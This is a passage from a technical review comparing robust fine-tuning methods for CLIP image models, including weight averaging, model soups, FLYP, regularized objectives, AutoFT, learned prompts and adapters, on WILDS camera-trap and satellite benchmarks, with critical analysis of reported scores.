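The identical iWildCam scores in the first two rows suggest that the validation data favoured $\alpha=1$, which means no averaging. For models trained with LP-FT, averaging raised the iWildCam score on new cameras slightly, from 34.7 to 35.7. On FMoW, Goyal and colleagues saw no gain for LP-FT or any other existing method they tested.

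Morelli and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ was 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW. They compare the averaged models with a fine-tuned model whose scores, 35.6 on new cameras and 40.2 on later satellite images, they took from another paper. The averaged model scores lower than that model on both iWildCam measures and slightly higher on FMoW. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned model that went into the average, so the best average should not score below that model on the measure used to choose $\alpha$. The model they averaged for iWildCam was therefore probably weaker than the one they compared it with. Their results are better evidence that an $\alpha$ of 0.5 is too low for this model than that averaging does harm.

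The way Goyal and colleagues chose $\alpha$ cannot fully explain the conflict. With the larger model, averaging raised ID scores on both tasks, so the same procedure would probably have found a useful $\alpha$ there. Model size is one possible reason for the difference, because the larger CLIP model is better zero-shot on both tasks, so moving the fine-tuned weights back towards the zero-shot weights does less harm.

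Another is how well the fine-tuned model was trained. Goyal and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and stopped training early based on ID validation scores, which may have left less for averaging to improve. They also list another fine-tuned ViT-L that scored 55.8 ID and 41.4 OOD on iWildCam, both higher than Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Better training alone might therefore have produced some of the 6.2-point gain, but the averaged model's 46.1 is still well above 41.4.

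For FMoW, the evidence supports a gain of a few points for the larger CLIP model and at best a small gain for ViT-B/16, and that only with $\alpha$ close to 1. Tuning both sizes in the same way would show whether size explains the difference.

### Choosing α without OOD labels

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ for users who know nothing about the new data. For the two CLIP models they examined in detail on ImageNet, this value came within half a point of the best average accuracy under shift, though it lost up to 2.4 points on a single test set. The results for ViT-B/16 on iWildCam and FMoW show that this default can be a poor choice when the zero-shot model is weak.

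Choosing $\alpha$ by ID accuracy tends to keep too much of the fine-tuned model, as the results for ViT-L/14@336px show:

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Under distribution shift, the model using the $\alpha$ with the best ImageNet accuracy scores about 2 points lower than with the best $\alpha$, but 7 points higher than the fine-tuned model.

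Another rule is to take the smallest $\alpha$ whose ID accuracy at least matches the fine-tuned model's. For ViT-L/14@336px, that is 0.40, which gives 77.3% on the shifted sets. The rule comes within 1.7 points of the best average OOD accuracy for all six models for which Wortsman and colleagues list results at many values of $\alpha$. The default of 0.5 does about as well on these models, so the rule is more useful as a safeguard on tasks like iWildCam, where ViT-B/16 at 0.5 lost at least 6 points of ID macro F1.

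Trying a new $\alpha$ requires no training, so labelled images from even a few additional cameras, such as the WILDS validation cameras, could help settle the choice. (A later section covers interpolation for single camera sites.)

Some methods use unlabelled images from the new source. AdaMerging, described in *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), uses test data to set a separate coefficient for each layer. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) balances a zero-shot and a learned model by calibrating their predictions, also without labels. But it combines the models' outputs, so the balance it finds may not be a good $\alpha$ for averaging their weights.

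### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. *Model soups* proposes averaging the weights of several versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best version and tries adding the others in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's validation accuracy does not drop. The greedy soup therefore cannot do worse than the best single version on the validation data.

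Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, and the greedy soup kept five of the resulting models.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best single model | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Averaged outputs of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The best two single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points under shift, so choosing between them by validation score risks picking the one that does worse under shift. A soup reduces that risk. Models fine-tuned at very high learning rates do not average well, because the error rises along the line between their weights, but the greedy procedure usually leaves them out. Averaging a soup with the zero-shot model, as in WiSE-FT, further improved accuracy under shift.

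On iWildCam, a soup of ViT-L models scored 57.6 ID and 43.3 OOD, according to the leaderboard results that Goyal and colleagues list. The fine-tuned ViT-L mentioned above scored 55.8 and 41.4, just under 2 points lower on both measures. The reported uncertainties are 1.9 points for each ID score and 0.5 to 1.0 for the OOD scores. WiSE-FT has a higher OOD score of 46.1, but it used a CLIP model with higher-resolution input, so the comparison does not show that WiSE-FT is the better method.

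### Merging in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly combines models trained on different domains or tasks. *DA-MergeLoRA* (2026) trains a small network to weight several adapters (small sets of additional parameters) for a new domain. With ViT-B/16, average accuracy was 2.8 points higher on FMoW and 2.7 higher on Camelyon17 than with L2C, an earlier adaptation method for the same encoder, and worst-case accuracy on FMoW was 11.4 points higher. On iWildCam, accuracy rose by 0.2 points but macro F1 fell by 1.6, so the method probably did worse on some of the rarer species. These results do not show whether the method beats averaging with the zero-shot model.

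*Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) averaged models fine-tuned for different tasks and tested them on datasets that none of them had trained on. The averaged model had a mean accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 67.8% for the pretrained model and 65.6% for the individual fine-tuned models. Averaging therefore recovered the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but improved on the pretrained model by only 0.4 percentage points. On PatchCamelyon, a tumour-detection task that none of the models had learned, the pretrained model scored 51.0% and the averaged model 51.3%, both close to guessing.

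## Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss and other constraints

WiSE-FT adjusts the weights after ordinary fine-tuning, while other methods change the training itself. The simplest is FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), in which Goyal and colleagues turn each label into a caption and continue training CLIP with its original contrastive loss.

### FLYP and ordinary fine-tuning, step by step

Ordinary fine-tuning uses CLIP's text encoder only once, to turn the class names into starting weights $w_1,\dots,w_C$ for the final classifier. Training then changes those weights and the image encoder. For an image with vector $u$ and correct class $y$, it lowers the cross-entropy loss

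$$-\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot u}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{w_c\cdot u}}$$

FLYP fine-tunes both CLIP encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining, without adding a separate classifier. For each batch of 256 labelled images (512 on ImageNet), it turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of an ocelot", using a randomly chosen template. It then updates the encoders to lower the loss on these image-caption pairs. After training, it classifies images the same way as zero-shot CLIP, but with the new encoders.

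One text encoder produces the vectors for all the classes, so training on an ocelot photograph can also shift the vectors of animals with similar descriptions. In ordinary fine-tuning, each class has its own weights.

The contrastive loss also compares each image with the captions in its batch rather than with the list of classes, so it can count correct captions as wrong when a class appears more than once. For example, if 34% of the images in a camera-trap batch are empty, about 87 images get a caption that means "empty". If those captions have the same wording, the loss counts 86 correct captions as wrong for each of these images, and the model can give the caption paired with the image a probability of at most 1/87.

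### FLYP's results

With ViT-B/16, FLYP raised macro F1 on the old iWildCam cameras from 48.1 for ordinary fine-tuning to 52.2. On new cameras, the score rose only from 35.0 to 35.6, and the 95% confidence interval for FLYP is ±1.2. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 41.3%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40.4% for LP-FT. The confidence intervals on FMoW are between 0.7 and 1.0 points, so FLYP probably beats ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images, but its lead over LP-FT could be due to chance.

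Goyal and colleagues report an average OOD gain of 4.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning on seven test sets. The gain averages 5.4 points on the five ImageNet variants, but is only 0.6 on iWildCam and 2.1 on FMoW.

FLYP's best iWildCam result is 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD, compared with 55.8 and 41.4 on the WILDS leaderboard for ordinary fine-tuning of a large vision transformer. But the two differ in more than the loss. The FLYP model, ViT-L/14@336px, takes higher-resolution images, and its scores include averaging with the zero-shot weights. Wortsman and colleagues got 55.8 ID and 46.1 OOD with the same network and the same kind of averaging, but with the ordinary loss. So FLYP seems to add about 4 points on cameras seen in training, as it did with the smaller model, and nothing on new ones. The two groups tuned their models separately, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it is much closer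 than the leaderboard comparison.

### Why does the pretraining loss help?

Goyal and colleagues changed parts of FLYP one at a time. The table shows how the iWildCam scores of ViT-B/16 moved.

| Change to FLYP | ID (points) | OOD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, still training both encoders | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss with equal weight | −2.6 | −0.5 |

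Training the text encoder therefore helps, but neither it nor the contrastive loss alone accounts for the whole ID gain. The OOD differences are too small to interpret given the uncertainty in FLYP's score. On ImageNet, a single caption template worked as well as 80, so variety in the captions does not seem to matter.

PatchCamelyon has only two classes, so about half the captions in a batch match any given image, but the loss counts all of them except the image's own caption as wrong. Surprisingly, removing these false negatives from the loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

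Goyal and colleagues attribute FLYP's gains to using exactly the same loss as in pretraining. They argue mostly by ruling out other explanations, and the match is not exact, since CLIP's pretraining used batches of 32,768 and captions written by people. Halving FLYP's batch size lowered OOD accuracy by about 1 point on ImageNet and half a point on FMoW, and did not lower it on iWildCam. A more direct test would take models pretrained with different losses and fine-tune each one with every loss.

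### What later methods hold in place

Most later methods add a penalty $R$ to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda R$$

The penalty grows as the model moves away from its pretrained version, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The methods differ in how they measure that movement. Penalizing the distance between old and new weights does little on these tasks. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, it scored 35.3 on new cameras and 39.4 on FMoW, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

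CAR-FT, the method of *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), preserves how the model classifies the context of an image, for example as a photo or a painting. Text vectors for a fixed list of contexts give each image a set of probabilities $p_{\text{ctx}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the pretrained model's probabilities and the fine-tuned model's:

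$$R=\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ctx}}(x;\theta)\big)$$

*StarFT* (2025) adds a penalty to FLYP's loss so that fine-tuning does not teach the model new shortcuts. A language model describes misleading details, which for camera traps might include the vegetation. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions on prompts containing these descriptions close to the zero-shot model's.

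Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, constrain the model's outputs directly, which they call function-space regularization. They make a randomly altered copy $\tilde{x}_i$ of each training image $x_i$ as a stand-in for OOD data. With $f_0$ for the pretrained model and $f_\theta$ for the fine-tuned one, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)-f_0(\tilde{x}_i)\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

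The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on altered images close to the pretrained model's. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on an image and its altered copy close to each other, and does not use the pretrained model. On new iWildCam cameras, either term alone raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 64% to at least 76%, and both together raised it to 78%. Altered photographs from old cameras still show the old scenery, so they are a limited substitute for photographs from new locations.

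SAE-FT, the method of Morelli and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each image vector $r$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $r\approx W_d s$. Each direction ideally stands for a recognizable visual feature. For ViT-B/16 the dictionary has 2,048 directions, and 16 of them are active for any one image. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the pretrained model's vectors, without labels, and then freeze it. With $\Delta r$ and $\Delta s$ for the changes that fine-tuning makes to an image's vector and features, the penalty is

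$$R=\lambda_{\text{resid}}\|\Delta r-W_d\Delta s\|^2+\frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|$$

Here $p$ is the size of the dictionary, $s_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ after fine-tuning, and $m_k$ is 1 if that feature was already active for the image before fine-tuning and 0 otherwise. The $\lambda_{\text{resid}}$ term discourages changes that the dictionary can't represent, and the $\lambda_{\text{add}}$ term discourages new features. Since exactly 16 features are always active, the model mostly has to reweight those that were already active. In one example, the pretrained model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its "schooner" feature was the strongest and its "pirate ship" feature was second, and SAE-FT kept both but reversed their order.

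On ImageNet, about 78% of the active features stayed the same after SAE-FT, compared with 19% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a much simpler penalty, $R=\|\Delta r\|^2$, 67% did.

### A training objective chosen with OOD labels

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, don't decide in advance what to preserve. Their objective is a weighted sum of nine terms:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_iL_i$$

The terms include the cross-entropy loss, the contrastive loss that FLYP uses, and two measures of distance from the pretrained weights. A search program tries 500 combinations of the nine loss weights, the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed. It fine-tunes the model for ten steps with each combination and scores the result on up to 1,000 labelled OOD images. The best combination is then used for a full training run on the ID data. For iWildCam, the 1,000 images come from the WILDS validation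 cameras.

Choi and colleagues put the extra computation at 5% or less of a fine-tuning run on most benchmarks. That looks low for iWildCam, where 500 trials of ten steps, with 256 images per step, amount to almost ten passes through the training set.

WILDS allows this use of its validation images, but it makes comparisons with FLYP and the other baselines uneven, because their settings were all chosen on ID data. In a test by Choi and colleagues with ViT-B/16, AutoFT scored 38.3 on new iWildCam cameras, compared with 35.6 for FLYP. When the search used ID instead of OOD validation images, AutoFT scored 35.8. Nearly all of its advantage came from the OOD labels rather than from having nine terms to choose from.

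An objective learned on FMoW scored only 35.5 on iWildCam, so each task needs its own search. But the search doesn't need many labels. With 200 labelled images the score was 37.2, and using more than 1,000 didn't raise it further.

Choi and colleagues did not tune the baselines on the same labels, so it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning would gain as much from them. When Kumar and colleagues chose settings by OOD accuracy on their own version of FMoW, ordinary fine-tuning improved by 8 points. Adding the 1,000 images to the training set would be another obvious baseline.

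### The results side by side

All iWildCam scores in the table are macro F1. FMoW scores are accuracy for ID data and worst-region accuracy for OOD data, except that Yuan and colleagues report accuracy over all regions. They also list two FMoW ID scores per model, and the table gives their average.

| Method | CLIP model | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
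| Ordinary fine-tuning (Goyal and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| CAR-FT | ViT-B/16 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| StarFT | ViT-B/16 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| Penalty on change in image vectors | ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | ViT-B/16 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| AutoFT | ViT-B/16 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 67.1 | 42.3 |
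| Function-space regularization | ViT-B/16 | 51.7 | 39.3 | 70.4 | 62.2 (all regions) |
| Function-space regularization | ViT-L/14 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 74.2 | 67.3 (all regions) |
| FLYP, averaged with zero-shot | ViT-L/14@336px | 59.9 | 46.0 | – | – |
| AutoFT, averaged with zero-shot | ViT-L/14@336px | 63.5 | 52.0 | 72.1 | 51.8 |

Function-space regularization has the highest ViT-B/16 score on new cameras, but most of its apparent 17-point gain comes from weak baselines. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning scored 22.3 on new cameras and FLYP scored 22.1, about 13 points below what Goyal and colleagues got with the same methods and network. With ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning scored a much higher 45.4, and function-space regularization scored 2 points less. On FMoW, function-space regularization was about 1 point ahead for both model sizes. Yuan and colleagues' description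 of the iWildCam data also does not match the official WILDS split, but their zero-shot scores are so close to Goyal and colleagues' that the test images are probably the same.

SAE-FT's lead is uncertain too. Its iWildCam score varied by ±1.6 points over three runs, more than its lead over StarFT. On FMoW, the simple penalty on image vectors matched it exactly, and Morelli and colleagues call the gains over that penalty marginal. The dictionary may still help on camera-trap images, where the simple penalty did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP is weak there, so penalizing every change to the image vectors probably blocks useful changes too.

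ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on these tasks. Morelli and colleagues also list CaRot, which combines FLYP's loss with a penalty for predictions that differ from those made with a running average of the model's weights. CaRot had the best ImageNet accuracy of the ViT-B/16 methods they compared, at 83.1%. But its worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 26.8%, 13 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

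### How much of the progress comes from the methods?

AutoFT's results allow a rough breakdown for new iWildCam cameras.

| Step | OOD macro F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 35.0 | – |
| Learned objective, chosen on ID images | 35.8 | 0.8 |
| Learned objective, chosen on OOD images | 38.3 | 2.5 |
| Averaging with the zero-shot weights | 39.3 | 1.0 |
| Larger network with higher-resolution input | 52.0 | 12.7 |

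How the 17 points divide between the larger network and the method depends on which is counted first. Wortsman and colleagues report a score of 39.9 for ordinary fine-tuning of a large vision transformer, the leaderboard lists 41.4, and Yuan and colleagues report 45.4. Counting the larger network first would therefore attribute 5 to 10 points to it, leaving more for the method than the reverse order does. In none of these papers was ViT-L/14 trained in the same way at both resolutions, so the effect of resolution alone is unknown.

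The spread between those three scores is wider than most of the differences between methods, which is a reason for caution when comparing methods. It must come largely from training settings and other details. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, an early set of experiments on WILDS, found that minor changes in settings raised the baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. On iWildCam, validation scores predicted test scores only weakly, which makes good settings hard to find.

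The best score on new cameras has risen by 6 points since 2022, from FLYP's 46.0 to AutoFT's 52.0. Both used ViT-L/14@336px with weight averaging, so network size and resolution do not explain the gain. The ID score rose too, by 3.6 points, which would account for about 2.6 of the 6 points if the slope Baek and colleagues fitted for iWildCam holds here. Access to OOD labels probably explains much of the rest, but Choi and colleagues compared the use of ID and OOD validation images only on ViT-B/16, and reused the objective found there for the large model.

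Methods that don't use OOD labels have improved less. For ViT-B/16, they have gained about 1.5 points on FMoW since FLYP and perhaps 2 or 3 on new cameras, which is close to the variation between runs.

As of late 2026, AutoFT appears to have the best published scores for fine-tuned CLIP models on both tasks, with a macro F1 of 52.0 on new iWildCam cameras and a worst-region accuracy of 51.8% on later FMoW images. The next-best FMoW score, 50.3%, comes from ordinary fine-tuning of the same network with its first (embedding) layer frozen. An ecologist without any labelled photographs from new cameras should expect a macro F1 closer to the 46 that FLYP and WiSE-FT reached. Even AutoFT's model scores 11.5 points lower on new cameras than on old ones.

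## Learned prompts and small adapters trained on few examples

LP-FT, WiSE-FT and FLYP change every weight of CLIP's image encoder. A user can instead freeze both encoders and train a small number of extra parameters. This takes less memory and fewer labelled images, and it might also preserve CLIP's robustness because the pretrained weights don't change.

### What each method trains

CoOp, the method of *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), replaces the hand-written words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with $M$ vectors that training adjusts. The input to the text encoder for class $c$ is

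$$t_c=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,e_c]$$

where $e_c$ stands for the word vectors of the class name. The learned vectors need not correspond to any real words. All classes can share them, or each class can have its own.

CoCoOp, from *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network $h$ turns the image vector $u$ into a shift, which is the same for every prompt vector:

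$$v_m(u)=v_m+h(u)$$

The text encoder then has to process a new set of prompts for each image. On iWildCam, that means 182 prompts per photograph.

CLIP-Adapter leaves the prompts alone and puts a small two-layer network after the image encoder:

$$u'=s\,\text{relu}(uW_1)W_2+(1-s)\,u$$

Training adjusts only the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The share $s$ controls how much of the new vector comes from the adapter and how much from the original image vector.

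LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers developed for language models, changes weight matrices inside the encoders. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix $W_0$:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is $d\times k$, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with a small rank $r$. Training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, that is 6,144 instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. (A later section covers LoRA at single camera sites.)

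The table gives typical sizes for ViT-B/16.

| Method | What it trains | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 16 shared vectors of 512 numbers | 8,192 |
| CoCoOp | 4 vectors and a network with 32 hidden units | 35,360 |
| Linear probe | 182 classes, 512 weights each | 93,184 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Two matrices in each of 12 image-encoder layers | 147,456 |
| CLIP-Adapter | Two layers with 256 hidden units | about 263,000 |
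| Full fine-tuning | Both encoders | 149 million |

### Does training fewer parameters preserve robustness?

There are good reasons to expect that it would. A model with 149 million trainable weights can easily memorize a few hundred photographs, including their backgrounds. Freezing the encoder also prevents the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged, and its class vectors must be outputs of the text encoder.

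The number of trained parameters does not limit how far a model's predictions can move. CLIP-Adapter passes every image vector through the same trained matrices, so it can change the vectors even for images of animals it has never seen. WiSE-FT changes all the weights but then moves them partway back to their original values.

A common test of what such methods preserve is to train on some of a dataset's classes and then classify images of the others. *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (2024) compares several methods this way, reporting average accuracy over 11 datasets.

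| Method | Trained classes (%) | New classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 |
| MaPLe | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| CLIPood | 83.9 | 74.5 |
| The paper's full fine-tuning method | 85.5 | 77.1 |

CoOp, which trains the fewest parameters, loses 11 points on new classes, while a method that trains the whole model gains 3. CoCoOp recovers most of CoOp's loss by making the prompt depend on the image, but *MaPLe* (2022) reports that it beats zero-shot CLIP on new classes in only 4 of the 11 datasets. MaPLe, which learns prompts for both encoders, beats zero-shot CLIP in 6.

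CLIPood also trains the whole image encoder. Its loss accounts for how similar the class names are, and it averages the model's weights from different points in training, counting those from the start and end most. This averaging resembles WiSE-FT and may explain why CLIPood keeps its accuracy on new classes. CLIPood was tested on ImageNet variants and on DomainBed, a group of smaller shifts, but Vogt-Lowell and colleagues point out that it was not tested on WILDS.

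### An adapter moved from Africa to America

The new-class test changes the labels but not where the images come from. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) changed both in *WildIng*. They trained models on 230,971 photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a 46-class camera-trap collection from the African savanna, and tested them on Beery and colleagues' photographs from the American Southwest. An animal detector had cropped the pictures in both collections.

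The American photographs come in two test sets, "cis" (13,052 images) and "trans" (17,114 images). Only the cis images come from cameras that also supplied the American training set. A model trained on African photographs has seen images from neither group of cameras, so both sets are OOD here, and the difference between its results on them is weak evidence about robustness.

| Model | Trained parameters | Serengeti (%) | Cis (%) | Trans (%) |
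|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 0 | – | 39.14 | 34.67 |
| CLIP with adapter | 262,914 | 84.77 | 27.45 | 16.17 |
| WildCLIP | about 86 million | 68.73 | 41.62 | 37.52 |
| WildCLIP-LwF | about 86 million | 69.53 | 43.67 | 40.17 |

Both the region and the species change when the score falls from 84.77% to 16.17%, so Santamaria and colleagues overstate the effect of location by presenting the fall as a failure to generalize to a new region. The American set has 16 classes, including bobcats and raccoons, which do not live in the Serengeti. The adapter can be tested on these species only because CLIP's text encoder turns any class name into a vector. A linear probe can predict only a fixed list of 46 classes, so it could not be tested on them.

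The comparison with CLIP without the adapter is fairer, because it uses the same photographs and classes. In that comparison, training the adapter on photographs from Africa lowered the score by 11.7 points on the cis set and 18.5 on the trans set. The adapter scores are averages over 100 training runs with standard deviations of about 3 points, so chance does not explain the drop. Adapters also lowered the scores of two other pretrained models.

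A likely reason is that the training loss only rewards moving image vectors towards the text vectors of African animals, and does not constrain where the vectors of a coyote or a raccoon end up. The experiment cannot separate the drop in accuracy due to new species from the drop due to new scenery, but a test on another African park with the same animals would.

WildCLIP trains the whole image encoder, over 300 times as many parameters as the adapter, yet does slightly better than CLIP without further training on both American sets, so the number of trained parameters does not explain the pattern. WildCLIP-LwF, which adds a penalty for losing what the model learned in pretraining, does better still. Both are much less accurate than the adapter on the Serengeti images, so they may have kept more of CLIP's general ability partly because they specialized less.

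The adapter can also work well in America if it is trained on photographs from there. With 12,313 of them, it scored 79.45% on the cis set and 69.10% on the trans set, which comes from cameras not used in training. A biologist in Arizona would get far better results by labeling some local photographs than by using an adapter trained in Tanzania.

### Adding descriptions in words

The appearance of a species in words stays the same when the background and lighting change. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2024), in *CATALOG*, tried to use this. Their model represents each photograph in two ways and compares both with a description of each species:

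1. ChatGPT writes a description of the species. CLIP's text encoder turns it, together with templates such as "a photo captured by a camera trap of a {}", into vectors, and their average $t_c$ represents class $c$.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the cropped photograph into a vector $u$.
3. LLaVA, a multimodal language model, describes the animal in the photograph. A text encoder called BERT turns this description into a vector, and a small trained network maps it to a vector $l$ of the same length as CLIP's.

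The score for class $c$ is a weighted average of two cosines:

$$S_c=w\cos(u,t_c)+(1-w)\cos(l,t_c)$$

Only the small network in the third step is trained, on the Serengeti photographs. The best weight $w$ was 0.6. The successor, WildIng, replaces both CLIP and BERT with Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. It drops the templates, sets $w$ to 0.5, and trains 813,339 parameters.

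| Model | Class descriptions | Cis (%) | Trans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untrained | "A photo of a {}" | 39.14 | 34.67 |
| CLIP, untrained | Templates and ChatGPT | 44.39 | 34.73 |
| CATALOG | Templates and ChatGPT | 48.59 | 41.92 |
| Long-CLIP, untrained | Camera-trap templates | 46.67 | 37.18 |
| Long-CLIP, untrained | ChatGPT | 40.32 | 39.11 |
| WildIng | Camera-trap templates | 47.62 | 38.96 |
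| WildIng | ChatGPT | 50.06 | 39.96 |

CATALOG gains 9.5 points over plain CLIP on the cis set and 7.3 on the trans set. About half of the cis gain comes from better wording, without any training. Nearly all of the trans gain comes from the LLaVA descriptions and the trained network.

Training helps WildIng less. Untrained Long-CLIP with camera-trap templates comes within about 3 points of the full model on both sets, and WildIng's scores vary by about 2 points between training runs. WildIng also scores 2 points below CATALOG on the trans set.

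WildIng's accuracy depends on which language model generates the species descriptions. With text from three other language models (LLAMA, Qwen and Phi), its cis accuracy was between 28.8% and 29.7%, about 20 points lower than with ChatGPT and well below untrained Long-CLIP. Santamaria and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the descriptions. Someone without access to a suitable language model would be better off with the templates. LLaVA's descriptions of the photographs can also cause classification errors. It wrongly described one animal as a horse, and its description of a blurry photograph was too vague to help.

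Both papers also report about 90% accuracy on the Serengeti test set, but for versions whose image encoder was trained too. The 40% to 50% scores in America came from different versions, so these results do not show that one model does well on both continents.

### Few labelled images on WILDS

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 and an ordinary vision transformer of the same size on random fractions of the FMoW and iWildCam training sets. The smallest fraction, 3%, contains about 2,300 satellite images or 3,900 camera-trap photographs, so "few-shot" here means thousands of images. They trained either the whole model or a linear probe, not prompts or adapters. The table shows OOD accuracy for FMoW and OOD macro F1 for iWildCam.

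| Task | Model | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Vision-only, fully fine-tuned | 24.3 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| FMoW | CLIP, linear probe | 30.8 | 35.4 | 40.4 |
| FMoW | CLIP, fully fine-tuned | 37.9 | 45.2 | 55.6 |
| iWildCam | Vision-only, fully fine-tuned | 9.7 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| iWildCam | CLIP, linear probe | 15.9 | 18.2 | 23.5 |
| iWildCam | CLIP, fully fine-tuned | 18.2 | 22.1 | 25.4 |

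CLIP's lead on FMoW is largest when there are the fewest labels. On iWildCam, CLIP trained on 5% of the photographs scored 21.6 on new cameras, more than the vision-only model trained on all of them. But the vision-only model is a weak baseline, because the ordinary WILDS network scores 31.0 with the full training set, well above every model in the table.

Full fine-tuning of CLIP also beat the linear probe on OOD data at every training size, even with 3% of the training data. With the vision-only model on iWildCam, however, the probe did better at 3% (13.9 against 9.7). CLIP's fine-tuning started from the text vectors of the class names, which may be why it needed fewer examples. All learning rates were chosen by OOD scores, so a real user would need labelled OOD images to do the same.

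Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP with stronger vision-only models in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* and found that none was consistently best. Their small training sets had 1,370 to 25,931 images for iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 for Camelyon17. They froze each ViT-B/16 encoder and trained a new classifier on its features. DINO and MSN, two of the vision-only models, learned their features from ImageNet images without using labels. The scores below are OOD accuracies averaged over three training sizes. For the WILDS tasks, they give each class equal weight and come from the validation cameras and hospital, not the official test sets.

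| Model | ImageNet variants (%) | iWildCam (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| DINO | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| MSN | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |

DINO beats CLIP by 7 points on tissue images but by less than a point on camera-trap images. CLIP is best on the ImageNet variants, but replacing its text vectors with a classifier trained on few labels halves its accuracy there. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues kept the text vectors when they fine-tuned CLIP, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

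Singh and colleagues also tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups. Most of these methods helped on ImageNet but often failed on the other two datasets. With the full iWildCam training set, LP-FT with CLIP scored 6.1 points below a plain classifier trained on MSN's features, though WiSE-FT with CLIP scored 4.8 points above it.

WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only combination that improved robustness on all three datasets at every training set size. For Camelyon17, however, $\alpha$ was set to 1, which normally means no weight averaging, so the gain there seems to come from the fine-tuning itself.

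### Learned prompts on WILDS

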